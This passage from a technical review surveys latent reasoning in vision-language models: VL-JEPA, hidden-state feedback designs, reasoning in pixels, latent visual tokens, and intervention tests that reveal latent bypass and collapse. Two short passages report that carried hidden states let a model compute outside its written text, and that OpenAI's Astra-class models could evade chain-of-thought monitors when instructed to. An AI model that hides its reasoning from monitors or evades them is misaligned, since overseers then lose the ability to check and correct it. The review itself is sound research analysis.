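Chen and colleagues compared VL-JEPA with a standard VLM that used the same vision encoder, training data and batch size. VL-JEPA's predictor had 0.5 billion parameters, while the VLM's language model had 1 billion. After 15 million examples, VL-JEPA scored 14.8 on a measure of video captioning and the VLM scored 7.1. In video classification, VL-JEPA's top five guesses included the right label 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the VLM.

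The result supports embeddings as a training target, but it has some weaknesses. Only the number of trainable parameters was halved, and VL-JEPA benefits from an existing text encoder that places similar sentences together. VL-JEPA's training rewards picking the right text from a set, which is what the classification test measures. Both captioning scores were low, so the comparison may not hold for well-trained models.

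A larger version of VL-JEPA, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 61.5% on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, and 69.9% on a counting test. These scores are comparable to those of older VLMs such as InstructBLIP, but PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, reached 76.8% on the counting test. VL-JEPA chose from a list of candidate answers in these tests, and Chen and colleagues picked benchmarks that emphasise perception over knowledge and reasoning.

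VL-JEPA can save decoding on long videos by producing a stream of embeddings and writing text only when the stream changes. On 218 videos averaging six minutes, one description every 2.85 seconds on average matched the quality of one every second. However, the method chose when to write by grouping the embeddings of each complete video, which a live system would not have. When VL-JEPA writes text, it takes about as long as the VLM.

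VL-JEPA is unusual evidence for a shared latent space because that space comes from text. The predictor only has to reproduce what the answer's embedding contains, so training doesn't reward it for keeping visual details that the captions leave out. It also makes a single prediction, without intermediate steps.

### Passing on the token and the hidden state

Recycler, which ByteDance's Seed research group published in October 2026, keeps the written chain of thought and adds a latent channel to it. Each step receives both the sampled token's embedding, as in an ordinary model, and the previous hidden state, as in Coconut. In the notation used earlier, with a learned matrix $R$ and slightly simplified, the sequence grows as follows:

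$$E_{t+1} = \big[E_t,\; e(x_{t+1}) + R\,\text{norm}(h_t)\big]$$

*Recycler* (2026) starts from an observation about small add-on networks that predict several tokens ahead, using the main model's hidden state as well as the token. An add-on network with about 2% of the main model's parameters predicted text about as well as a separate model 25% of the main model's size, evidently because the hidden state already contained most of the information it needed.

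Training is harder than generation, because each position needs the hidden state of the one before, and computing those in order would be slow. The model can instead make several passes over the text, processing all positions in parallel in each pass. The first pass uses ordinary embeddings, and in each later pass, every position also receives its predecessor's hidden state from the pass before. According to *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), an earlier design of the same kind, $k$ passes train the feedback over $k-1$ steps, and three passes are enough for the hidden states to settle. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) avoids the extra passes by computing the input states in advance from another language model's predictions.

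ByteDance reports that Recycler outperformed models with two to three times as many parameters, particularly in reasoning and mathematics, with almost no extra computation during generation. Gains in related work are smaller. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let every layer use the previous position's deeper layers, which raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 45.1% to 47.0% in a model with 4 billion parameters. They also found that feeding back a slightly earlier layer gave better predictions than feeding back the final layer, as Recycler does, perhaps because the final layer is specialised for producing the next token.

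*The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds similar feedback to a model that has already finished its training, using only a few billion more tokens. Recycler also improves when ByteDance adds the feedback late, though less than with early feedback. Laboratories could therefore adopt the method without retraining their models from scratch.

These designs partly avoid the choice between tokens and vectors, since the sampled token still gives each step an exact value while the hidden state carries extra information. But they weaken the argument that a long series of dependent steps has to go through the written text. *The Temporal Residual* found that with a carried state, even meaningless filler tokens add serial computation, so a model could do further work that doesn't appear in its text.

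### Reasoning in pixels

Image generators offer another test of whether models can work without words. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave current generators pictures of cards, each with a printed question and an empty answer box. The text prompt told the model only to complete the task on the card. Most open models scored 0%, even when the task was to copy a visible word.

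When a language model first rewrote the prompt, often including the answer, the score of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 rose from 0% to 86.0% and that of the video generator MiniMax-H3 rose from 1.4% to 98.3%. When Chu and colleagues deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompts, both scores fell to 0%. SenseNova, which can reason in text before it draws, produced a correct image for 99% of questions where its text contained the answer and 10% where it did not.

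Some generators failed at copying, which suggests that they didn't understand the prompt. Chu and colleagues therefore trained four of them to fill in the box. The four generators learned to copy with 80 to 93% accuracy, but their accuracy stayed at 0 to 2% on arithmetic and factual questions, even those in the training set. The training adjusted only small add-ons to the networks, so more extensive training might work better.

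A result on Qwen-Image-2.1, whose text encoder passes hidden states to its image generator, bears directly on the idea of a shared space. Chu and colleagues decoded those states for 150 factual questions, and in 140 cases the first token of the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens. The generator wrote none of the answers. The hidden states held at least a strong hint of the answer, but the generator had never learned to use them to write it.

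However, reasoning in vectors before generating an image can help. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports scores on a visual reasoning benchmark of 9.7 with latent steps, 7.1 with written steps and 7.5 with neither, though all three are low.

Chu and colleagues also trained models from scratch, with 7.6 to 458 million parameters and no text input or output. Each problem was a small picture containing printed text and sometimes curves, mazes or dots. One version drew the answer directly, while the other drew a series of frames, each adding a step to the last, and carried information between frames only in the picture. The table shows the percentage of new problems each version solved with 130 million parameters and equal training.

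| Task | Answer at once | Frame by frame |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 33.2 | 88.3 |
| Word problems | 1.2 | 78.6 |
| Trace a curve, then add the numbers on it | 17.0 | 49.2 |
| Calculate, then paint a region | 29.2 | 98.1 |

The frame-by-frame models learned from correct intermediate steps that the direct models never saw, which accounts for part of the gap. Training the direct models four times longer let them catch up on two of the six tasks, but not on the last two in the table. On word problems, the benefit of intermediate frames depended on model size, and accuracy was only 3.7% at 7.6 million parameters.

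Errors per step also fell predictably as models grew. On text tasks, the error rate fell from 17.4% at the smallest size to 3.7% at the largest, and a curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest model's error to within 2%. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on word problems from 23.7% to 84.6%, while the same amount of further supervised training raised it to at most 39.0%. Rewards can evidently improve a chain of continuous outputs if the model generates the outputs with some randomness.

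A model can therefore do symbolic reasoning in pixels, at least on narrow tasks with generated examples. Chu and colleagues didn't train a text model of the same size for comparison, so the experiments don't show that pixels are as efficient as tokens. The experiments also aren't evidence for latent computation, because the frames contain digits and words in a fixed font that a person can read. The improvement came from writing down intermediate results, even though no part of the model used text tokens.

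### What laboratories disclose about released models

As far as their makers have said, released general-purpose models reason mainly in text. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, describes existing leading models as writing down ideas in English to keep track of them. Image generation also relies on text reasoning, according to company documentation cited by Chu and colleagues. OpenAI states that a language model revises the prompt before the image tool draws, and Google states that Gemini image models always think in text first. Outsiders can't switch these steps off, so they can't test what the closed generators would do without them.

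Astra is a partial exception if, as reported, it repeats some of its layers within each step. It still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI says that keeping this text useful for monitoring is a core goal of its research. The company also found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors when instructed to. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline in monitorability to more intelligent models and not to "architecture changes". OpenAI has not published Astra's design, so outsiders cannot check his explanation by comparing Astra with a version that lacks the repeated layers.

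Makers of open models disclose more. Meituan and Alibaba describe how images enter their models. Xiong and colleagues note that Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini sends each token through its middle layers three times. Google and Anthropic do not appear to have disclosed whether Gemini or Claude also passes hidden states from one step to the next. ByteDance has published Recycler but does not appear to have said whether any of its released models uses it.

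## Training comparisons on visual and spatial questions

Most researchers who want a VLM to reason in latent tokens start with a finished open model, nearly always Qwen2.5-VL, which Alibaba released in early 2025. They retrain it on anything from a thousand to several hundred thousand examples. The retrained models usually score a few points higher than versions trained on the same data without latent tokens. How much of that gain can be credited to the latent tokens depends heavily on the baseline. On one maze test, a model that answers directly beats a model that reasons in both words and latent tokens.

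### The common recipe

According to *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026), these models typically generate a start marker, a few latent tokens, an end marker and then the answer. The latent loop is the same as Coconut's. Designers usually fix the number of latent tokens, because models are bad at deciding when to stop. When Li, Sun and colleagues let the model decide when to stop in *Latent Visual Reasoning* (2025), its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 81.7% to 39.8%.

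Coconut's designers had no correct vectors to train towards. Images offer a substitute called an oracle latent, a target vector computed from a picture that would help with the question. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Mental Imagery*, use oracle latents in a method called Mirage. One of their tasks shows the model a map of a maze and asks for the moves that lead to the goal. Training goes as follows:

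1. A program draws the correct route on the map with red arrows. The result is the helper image.
2. A larger VLM receives the maze, the answer and the helper image, and writes an explanation that refers to the helper image partway through.
3. The model in training encodes the helper image, and averaging reduces the patch vectors to four oracle latents.
4. The four vectors take the helper image's place in the explanation. The model learns to write the words around them and to produce the vectors themselves.
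5. The oracle latents are dropped. The model now produces four latent tokens of its own, and only the text counts towards the loss, though the training signal still flows back through the latent tokens.
6. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, with a small bonus for the right format.

The loss in step 4 adds ordinary next-token prediction to an alignment term. In Li and colleagues' version, it is

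$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|h_j - v_j\|^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p\big(y_i \mid h_1,\dots,h_K,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the text tokens, $h_j$ is the hidden state at the $j$-th of $K$ latent positions, $v_j$ is the oracle latent for that position, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the alignment term. Mirage uses cosine similarity in place of squared distance, so only the direction of each vector matters.

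A new maze has no red arrows. The model has to compute four vectors from the plain map that resemble a summary of the solved map, so it must find much of the route before or while it produces them. The latent tokens can only help by storing that partial result.

Step 5 matters more than step 4. Mirage planned 58% of routes correctly with both steps, 52% without step 4, and 21% without step 5. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying the target vectors takes capacity away from answering the question. Step 4 also creates a mismatch, because the model learns to write the text after the latent tokens using the true vectors, but in use it has only its own imperfect ones.

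### Where the target vectors come from

Mirage needs a helper image for every training example, while LVR, the method of Li and colleagues, needs only a box around the relevant part of the photograph. LVR's oracle latents are the patch vectors inside that box, which are already in the language model's context. Reproducing them may help by singling out the right region, but it can't supply any detail the model lacked. LanteRn also starts from boxes, but averages the features of each region down to a fixed number of vectors.

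*Monet* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains latent tokens without copying image features. The first round of training teaches the model to use helper images. In the second, the latent tokens can attend to the helper image but the text after them can't, so any visual detail from it has to reach the text through the latent tokens. The loss compares the model's hidden states, on the words that describe what the helper image shows, with those of a frozen copy that sees the image directly. The latent tokens from this round then become the targets for a final model that never sees the helper image. Wang and colleagues had to restrict the comparison loss so that it changed the model only through the latent tokens. When they removed the restriction, accuracy on a visual search test fell from 82.2% to 46.1%, presumably because the model could then reduce the loss without improving its latent tokens.

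ILVR uses a slowly updated copy of the model to select the relevant features of a helper image. 3DThinker aligns its latent tokens with the features of a model that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions. SkiLa, described in *Sketch-in-Latents* (Tong, Gu and colleagues, 2025), takes its targets from an outside image encoder, which a small trained network connects to the language model. It scored 84.3% on the same visual search test, against 81.5% when the targets came from Qwen's own vision encoder. Useful targets evidently don't have to come from a space the model already shares.

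Monet also changes the reward stage. The usual method, GRPO, can't train latent tokens directly, because they have no probability. Wang and colleagues assign them one by treating each latent token as a draw from a bell curve centred on what the updated model would produce. The probability ratio for a latent step becomes

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_{\text{old}} - h_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

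where $h_{\text{old}}$ is the latent token from the recorded attempt, $h_\theta$ is the updated model's version and $\sigma$ is a fixed width. After a successful attempt, training pulls the new latent tokens towards the recorded ones. On VisualPuzzles, a set of abstract puzzles unlike the training data, this raised accuracy from 30.5% to 35.0%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 31.5%.

### Spatial puzzles

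Mirage's maze experiments come closest to directly comparing words, pictures and latent tokens. Every model below learned from the same 1,000 examples per task. The first task is to predict where a given list of moves leads, and the second is to plan a route. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Predicting the outcome | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 6 |
| Answer only | 83 | 72 |
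| Answer, with latent tokens | 86 | 76 |
| Written reasoning | 84 | 47 |
| Written reasoning, with latent tokens | 87 | 58 |
| Generated images (MVoT) | 61 | 11 |

On route planning, the fairer estimate of the benefit from latent tokens is the four points they added to answer-only training. Even this may be slightly too high, since Mirage trains on the examples in two stages and it isn't clear that the baselines had as many training steps. The larger gain that Yang and colleagues emphasise, 11 points, is over written reasoning, which was a poor baseline. Training on answers alone scored 25 points higher than written reasoning, and 14 points higher than written reasoning with latent tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that the written explanations came from another model and contained mistakes, and that written reasoning may not help with tasks that depend mostly on perception.

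The poor result for generated images is weak evidence about how well images work as a medium for reasoning. MVoT builds on a different base model, which can generate images. When its developers trained it on 6,846 examples, they reported a score on the first task only about two points below Mirage's.

On other spatial tests, Mirage's lead over the best baseline was small with the 7-billion-parameter model. It solved 88% of jigsaw puzzles from BLINK, a collection of visual tasks, against 87% for answer-only training. On SAT-Real, a set of questions about how a scene would change after a movement, it scored 72%, against 71% for reinforcement learning alone. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were larger, at five points on the jigsaws and nine on SAT-Real.

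Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues (2025) trained on far more data in *Mull-Tokens* and found a clearer advantage. Their method uses one kind of latent token for both visual and verbal content. In a warm-up stage, one of these tokens precedes each word or picture in a worked solution. Its hidden state is trained to predict the word or match the picture's averaged image vector. Training then drops the worked solutions, and the model learns to answer after a fixed row of 20 latent tokens, with no direct target for what they contain.

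All versions below used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the same three datasets. The interleaved version follows Mirage, combining written reasoning with latent tokens for images. The last column averages four spatial reasoning benchmarks, including one on video and one on robot scenes.

| Training | BLINK jigsaws | BLINK spatial tasks | SAT-Real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 58.7 | 61.4 | 71.7 | 50.9 |
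| Written reasoning | 69.3 | 58.0 | 68.3 | 48.9 |
| Written reasoning, then GRPO | 72.0 | 58.6 | 69.0 | 48.5 |
| Interleaved, as in Mirage | 68.7 | 59.2 | 74.0 | 50.5 |
| Mull-Tokens | 74.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 53.9 |
| Mull-Tokens, then GRPO | 74.7 | 67.1 | 77.0 | 54.0 |

Answer-only training again beat written reasoning overall, and this time it also narrowly beat the Mirage-style model. That model rarely switched to latent tokens by itself, and when Ray and colleagues forced it to, its BLINK score fell by two points. Mull-Tokens beat every alternative on average. Its best-known result, a 16-point gain on jigsaws, is relative to answer-only training, and its lead over written reasoning with GRPO was only 2.7 points.

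However, Mull-Tokens are weak evidence for passing vectors from step to step, because the method doesn't pass any. Each token is an ordinary placeholder from the vocabulary, much like the pause tokens in the Coconut experiments, and the useful information is in the hidden states that the network computes at those positions in one pass. When Ray and colleagues instead fed each hidden state back in as the next input, the model still beat answer-only training but did worse than with placeholders, and its accuracy declined as they added latent steps. They attribute the decline to accumulating errors, which is what we would expect from the rounding argument.

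The model with 20 placeholders also needed the warm-up to beat answer-only training on BLINK's spatial tasks. Without it, the model scored 59.2%, compared with 61.4% for answer-only training. A warm-up on written solutions alone raised the score to 65.9%, and adding pictures raised it to 66.8%, so most of the advantage on BLINK came from the written solutions. The pictures mattered more on SAT-Real, where they raised accuracy from 71.3% to 77.7%. The answer-only baseline trained on the same questions but never on the worked solutions, so it had less information about how to solve them.

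A person can't read the contents of a Mull-Token. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) tries to solve this problem with latent tokens that a decoder can turn into line drawings. At each step, an extra network attached to the VLM uses the vectors of earlier pictures to produce a full set of image vectors. The decoder, which draws from these vectors, was trained separately on 50 million simple sketches.

The experiments used 47,800 training mazes and 500 test mazes of up to 5 by 5 squares. The text baseline was the same fine-tuned model working in words alone, so the underlying model had the same data and training steps, but the extra network had additional training of its own. Latent sketches raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B from 70.0% to 72.2%, or 11 more mazes, and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 52.6% to 53.0%, or two more. On 200 larger mazes, Gemma3 went from 8% to 10%, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no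 clear benefit. Including slightly altered copies of the training sketches, a routine training choice, had a much bigger effect. Without them, Gemma3's score fell to 54.2%.

Gemma3's drawings kept the maze's layout 99% of the time and contained a valid route for 75.6% of the 500 mazes. In at least 17 mazes, therefore, the model drew a valid route but still gave a wrong answer. A decoder of this kind lets people see what the latent tokens contain, but the model evidently doesn't always follow a correct picture.

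### Finding small details in photographs

LVR, Monet, LanteRn and SkiLa mainly target noticing details rather than working out a spatial arrangement. V* contains questions about small objects in large photographs, HRBench8K does the same at very high resolution, and MMVP uses pairs of images that differ subtly. In the table, both trained versions used the same questions and images, and the Monet baseline is the better of two. The LanteRn figures were measured after reinforcement learning.

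| Method and base model | Test | Untrained | Trained without latent tokens | Trained with latent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR, 7B | V* | 78.5 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| LVR, 7B | MMVP | 66.7 | 65.7 | 71.7 |
| Monet, 7B | V* | 76.4 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| Monet, 7B | HRBench8K | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| SkiLa, 7B | V* | 78.5 | 69.1 | 84.3 |
| LanteRn, 3B | Visual-CoT | 66 | 82 | 83 |
| LanteRn, 3B | BLINK object localisation | 48 | 47 | 54 |

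On V*, which has only 191 questions, LVR beat its baseline by five questions and Monet beat its own by three. Wang and colleagues also chose the best of four latent lengths at test time, which favours their method a little. LVR's six-point lead on MMVP is more convincing. Both methods were compared with baselines trained on the same data, but it is unclear whether the baselines trained for as many steps. LVR helped little on the spatial tasks in the same evaluation. It scored 52.0% on BLINK's jigsaws, above its fine-tuned baseline's 45.3% but the same as the model before fine-tuning, so the latent tokens may only have prevented damage from the fine-tuning.

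SkiLa's 15-point lead on V* is much weaker evidence for latent tokens than it appears. Tong and colleagues trained the baseline with the same settings but removed all the worked reasoning from its data, and its score dropped well below the untrained model's. SkiLa kept the written reasoning and added latent tokens. A version with latent tokens and no written reasoning scored 79.6%, about a point above the untrained model. The comparison lacks a model trained with the written reasoning and no latent tokens, which could show how much the latent tokens contributed to the full system's 84.3%.

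*LanteRn* compares latent tokens with a baseline that has the same data and markers but puts text tokens between the markers. After supervised training, the two versions scored about the same on questions from Visual-CoT, the dataset that supplied the training examples (81% with eight latent tokens, 80% with text). The latent version did worse on BLINK's questions about relative position (68% against 72%). After reinforcement learning, both versions were back to about the untrained model's level on those BLINK questions (81% for latent tokens, 80% for text). The latent version now had larger leads on locating objects (54% against 47%) and on V*'s questions about relative position (67% against 57%). In the best-controlled of these studies, then, latent tokens had mixed effects after supervised training but helped by one to ten points after reinforcement learning, depending on the test.

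DeepEyes, a VLM built on the same base model, instead brings visual detail into its reasoning by cropping the photograph and looking again. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it matched Monet exactly on V* but scored nearly three points lower on HRBench8K. Li and colleagues compared three released models with different training data on V*. LVR, which reasons in latent space, scored 81.7%, PixelReasoner, which crops, scored 80.1%, and Vision-R1, which reasons in text, scored 70.2%. But Vision-R1 scored 80.1% on V* when Tong and colleagues tested it, so its lower score in Li and colleagues' comparison may come mostly from how they ran the model.

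Other methods change the source of supervision or the type of input. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* introduces AMVL, which trains latent tokens without target images. During training, AMVL computes one distribution of latent tokens with access to the correct answer and another without it, then pulls the two towards each other. It adjusts both distributions so that the one without the answer learns something useful and the other can't simply encode the answer. AMVL raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V* from 76.4% to 84.3%. Training the same latent positions with next-token prediction alone reached 81.2%, so the new objective accounts for about three of the eight points gained. The supervised text baselines in that comparison have exactly the same scores as Monet's, so they don't provide a separate control.

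AMVL's most striking result is on BLINK's jigsaws, where accuracy rose from 45.3% to 77.3%. PixelReasoner reached 72.0% and PAPO, which reasons in text, reached 66.7%, so most of that gain is possible without latent tokens. *VideoLVR* (2026) extends latent visual reasoning to video. It takes its targets from regions at different moments and reports gains over two base models on five benchmarks.

### Why a higher score doesn't identify the cause

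Differences between papers are often larger than the gains reported within them. Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 45% on BLINK's jigsaws in the AMVL evaluation, 52% in Li and colleagues', 58% in Yang and colleagues' and 59% in Ray and colleagues'. Since the model was the same, the differences must come from prompts, image settings and scoring. Only comparisons within a paper are very informative, and even there, most results appear to come from a single training run.

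Even a fair comparison within one paper leaves several possible explanations for a latent method's advantage. LVR's training data includes boxes that mark which part of the photograph matters, and a baseline trained only on questions and answers doesn't get that information. A text model trained to write the box's coordinates before answering would be a better control. A latent method may also get more rounds of training or more positions at which to compute. Ray and colleagues' test without a warm-up suggests that extra positions alone don't help much, at least in their setting.

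The alignment loss could also improve the model without any reasoning in latent tokens. Learning to reproduce the vectors of the relevant region might train the network to attend to that region, and this effect would persist even if the latent tokens contained nothing useful at test time. Coconut's lead on ProsQA likewise came mostly from its training.

As a partial check, Wang and colleagues varied the number of latent tokens at test time. On the perception benchmarks, Monet did worst with none. This shows the model needs something between the markers, but a model trained to expect latent tokens might do badly without them whatever they contain. On VisualPuzzles, the version without Monet's special reward stage didn't consistently do better with latent tokens than without them.

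Two models could have the same score on a maze test even if one gets the route from its latent tokens and the other doesn't use them. In many experiments, altering the latent tokens hardly changes the answer.

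## Interventions that test whether answers depend on latent tokens

An experimenter can test whether a model uses its latent tokens by overwriting them. The model processes the image and the question and produces its latent tokens as usual. The experimenter then puts other vectors in their place, and the model writes its answer from the image, the question and the replacements. With $x$ for the image and question, $z$ for the model's own latent tokens, $z'$ for the replacements and $y$ for the answer, the test compares

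$$p(y \mid x, z) \qquad\text{with}\qquad p(y \mid x, \text{do}(z = z'))$$

where "do" means that the experimenter has set the latent tokens to $z'$ whatever $x$ is. If $z'$ contains nothing about the right answer and accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need the contents of $z$ to reach that accuracy.

Replacing latent tokens with zeros or random noise removes their information, but it can also disrupt the model simply because these replacements are unlike anything in its training. Latent tokens from another image have a familiar form but the wrong content. If a model relies on its latent tokens to count the mugs behind a kettle, replacing them with latent tokens from a photograph of a bicycle should make it miscount.

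### Four models that don't need their latent tokens

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) ran this test on LVR, Monet, ILVR and their own method, LanteRn. They replaced the latent tokens with zeros, noise, or vectors computed from part of an unrelated image. They also skipped them by putting the end marker straight after the start marker. The table gives accuracy on V*, in per cent. The LanteRn and Monet models had been trained with reinforcement learning.

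| Model | Own latent tokens | From another image | Noise | Zeros | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 63 | 61 | 60 | 65 | 46 |
| LVR | 80 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| LanteRn | 72 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| Monet | 82 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 78 |

For every model on V* and BLINK, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within two points. ILVR fell to 46% with one replacement but scored 65% with zeros, which contain no more information than an empty stretch. A drop under one replacement therefore doesn't prove that a model's answers depend on the information in its latent tokens. Monet gave a clearer example on GQA before its reinforcement learning, scoring 70.2% with its own latent tokens, 69.8% with latent tokens from an unrelated image and 33.8% with zeros. It needed vectors similar to its usual latent tokens, but they didn't have to contain information about the image in the question.

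The only partial exception was BabyVision, where Monet scored 36.3% with its own latent tokens and at most 31.1% with any replacement. But always choosing the most common option would have scored 38.5%, so this is weak evidence of useful reasoning.

Viveiros and colleagues tested whether the models would use better latent tokens by supplying oracle latents on questions from Visual-CoT, the main training source for three of the four methods. Accuracy rose by at most four points over the models' own latent tokens, and in every case some uninformative replacement came within a point of the oracle score or beat it. LVR, for example, scored 73% with its own latent tokens, 77% with oracle latents and 78% with none. Latent bypass, in which a model reaches its answer without using its latent tokens, therefore persists even when those tokens are good.

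### Why training leads to latent bypass

Viveiros and colleagues attribute the bypass to the training images, because the helper image is usually a crop of a photograph that the model already has in full. To test this explanation, they trained a version of LanteRn on the same data for the same number of steps, but with meaningless pause tokens in the latent positions. This version scored 79%, the same as the ordinary version scored when given oracle latents during the test.

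They then masked the relevant region of the photograph and computed the oracle latents from the intact crop, which made the latent tokens necessary. Each column of the table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained and tested on that kind of image.

| Contents of the latent positions | Original photographs | Relevant region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 79 | 75 |
| Vectors from an unrelated image | 78 | 61 |
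| Noise | 79 | 59 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 |
| Pause tokens, in a separately trained model | 79 | 59 |

The architecture can evidently use latent tokens when they hold information missing from the image. But the masked test is artificial, because no model could produce those tokens itself from a photograph with the relevant part masked.

A rotation puzzle avoids that problem. The puzzle shows the model a shape made of four to six squares, a rotated copy of it, and a third shape. The model must choose which of four options shows the third shape after the same rotation. Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn on 4,000 of these puzzles, with a helper image showing the rotation, and tested it on 400 more.

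| Contents of the latent positions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 86 |
| The model's own latent tokens | 33 |
| Oracle latents from another puzzle | 30 |
| Noise | 26 |
| Zeros | 25 |
| Pause tokens, in a separately trained model | 34 |
| Guessing | 25 |

The drop from 86% to 30% with vectors from another puzzle shows that this model depended on its latent tokens. But it couldn't produce good ones itself, and with its own tokens it did no better than the model with pause tokens. The 86% is also less impressive because the helper image apparently shows the third shape already rotated, which is essentially the right answer without its colours. Given that image in compressed form, the model only had to find the matching option. The puzzle shows that a VLM can learn to read a latent token, but the model mostly failed to work out the rotated shape, which is the step that would count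 as reasoning.

### Latent collapse

A second failure, latent collapse, helps to explain the 33%. In latent collapse, a model generates nearly identical latent tokens whatever the input. Viveiros and colleagues measured this on 300 Visual-CoT questions. In the table, similarity is the average cosine between the latent tokens of different questions. The last column shows how often a question's own oracle latent was among the ten closest to its generated latent tokens. Chance would give 3.3%. The table uses the versions of LanteRn and Monet from before reinforcement learning.

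| Model | Similarity, generated | Similarity, oracle | Own oracle in the closest ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 | 6.9% |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 | 10.0% |
| LanteRn | 0.98 | 0.60 | 6.3% |
| Monet | 0.91 | 0.96 | 7.0% |

A high average cosine doesn't prove that vectors carry no information, because small differences around a shared direction can still be informative. CLIP's vectors also lie in narrow cones, and Monet's oracle latents are even more alike than its generated ones. The last column is better evidence because it tests whether the differences between latents identify the right image, and they barely do. Subtracting the shared direction first would have made the test fairer.

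Accumulating errors explain only a little of the mismatch. When Viveiros and colleagues gave LVR oracle latents for the first six positions, the cosine similarity between its seventh latent token and the target rose from 0.43 to 0.48. But the first latent token, which has no earlier latent errors to affect it, also reached only 0.48.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, had reported similar failures for Monet, LVR and Mirage a few months earlier. They treat latent reasoning as a causal chain from input to latent tokens to answer, and found that each stage had little effect on the next. To test the input's effect on the latent tokens, they compared those tokens across 100 questions from five benchmarks. LVR's were nearly identical across questions from the second step and Monet's from about the fifth, while the hidden states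 behind ordinary written reasoning stayed varied. Mirage, tested on its own maze data, had the least varied latent tokens of the three.

To test the second link, they put one fixed vector into every latent position for every question. Monet's accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3% on V*, from 71.1% to 70.1% on HRBench4K, and from 46.9% to 46.2% on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of questions about detailed real-world photographs. Mirage's fully trained version scored 77.0% on its mazes with its own latent tokens and between 76.2% and 77.2% with a fixed vector or noise. Its score fell to 35.5% only with values close to zero, which made the model repeat itself. So Mirage's gain on mazes over training without latent tokens probably didn't come from the contents of its vectors at test time.

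A probing test was less conclusive. Li and colleagues wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the image regions that Monet's latent tokens were supposed to represent, then gave Monet only the latent tokens and the new question. Monet answered 76.7% correctly with the image, but with only the latent tokens it did worse than guessing from the question's text. Thirty questions is a small sample, and a latent token produced to answer a question about a mug's colour need not encode its shape. Monet had also never learned to answer from latent tokens alone.

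### A text-only version of Monet's training data

If the latent tokens contribute so little, text might work just as well. Li and colleagues built CapImagine by replacing each helper image in Monet's training data with a sentence or two about what it shows. A small VLM wrote these descriptions, covering either the enlarged region or what the added lines or marks revealed. The researchers then smoothed the text and removed ambiguous questions and wrong answers, which cut the dataset from 125,000 examples to 17,000. They trained the model on this data to write such descriptions before answering.

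All the models in the table start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The marker versions have one special token where CapImagine has a description. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | V* | HRBench4K | HRBench8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 68.0 | 63.8 | 45.8 |
| Monet, 125,000 examples | 83.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 46.9 |
| Marker, 125,000 examples | 82.7 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 46.1 |
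| Monet, filtered 17,000 | 79.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 | not given |
| Marker, filtered 17,000 | 82.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| CapImagine, filtered 17,000 | 85.9 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 54.8 |

CapImagine's best-known results, reported in the paper's introduction, are leads over Monet of 4.0 points on HRBench8K and 4.9 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, but the paper's results table implies leads of 2.7 and 7.9. When both methods used the same 17,000 examples, CapImagine led by 6.3 points on V*, 3.4 on HRBench4K and 2.8 on HRBench8K.

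The marker versions suggest that better data and simpler training, rather than the descriptions, explain much of CapImagine's lead. A model trained on the full data with one meaningless token per helper image roughly matched Monet, which also had reinforcement learning. With the filtered data, it beat the retrained Monet on all three benchmarks. Descriptions added between zero and 3.2 points. Li and colleagues also kept the best checkpoint from CapImagine's training run, which favours it slightly. Still, the comparison gives no sign that passing vectors helped, and decoding in words took about as long as decoding Monet's mixture of words and vectors.

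CapImagine does depend on its text. When another language model rewrote the descriptions so that they led to a wrong answer, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. Li and colleagues contrast this with Monet, whose answers barely changed when its latent tokens were replaced with a fixed vector. The two tests aren't equivalent, because only the rewritten descriptions pointed to a wrong answer. Giving Monet latent tokens from a question with a different answer would be a closer match.

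### Vectors, markers and format

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did that kind of swap in *Beyond Visual Memory* and also separated the latent vectors from the two markers around them. A higher score could come from the vectors, the markers, or the format as a whole, which gives the model extra positions for computation.

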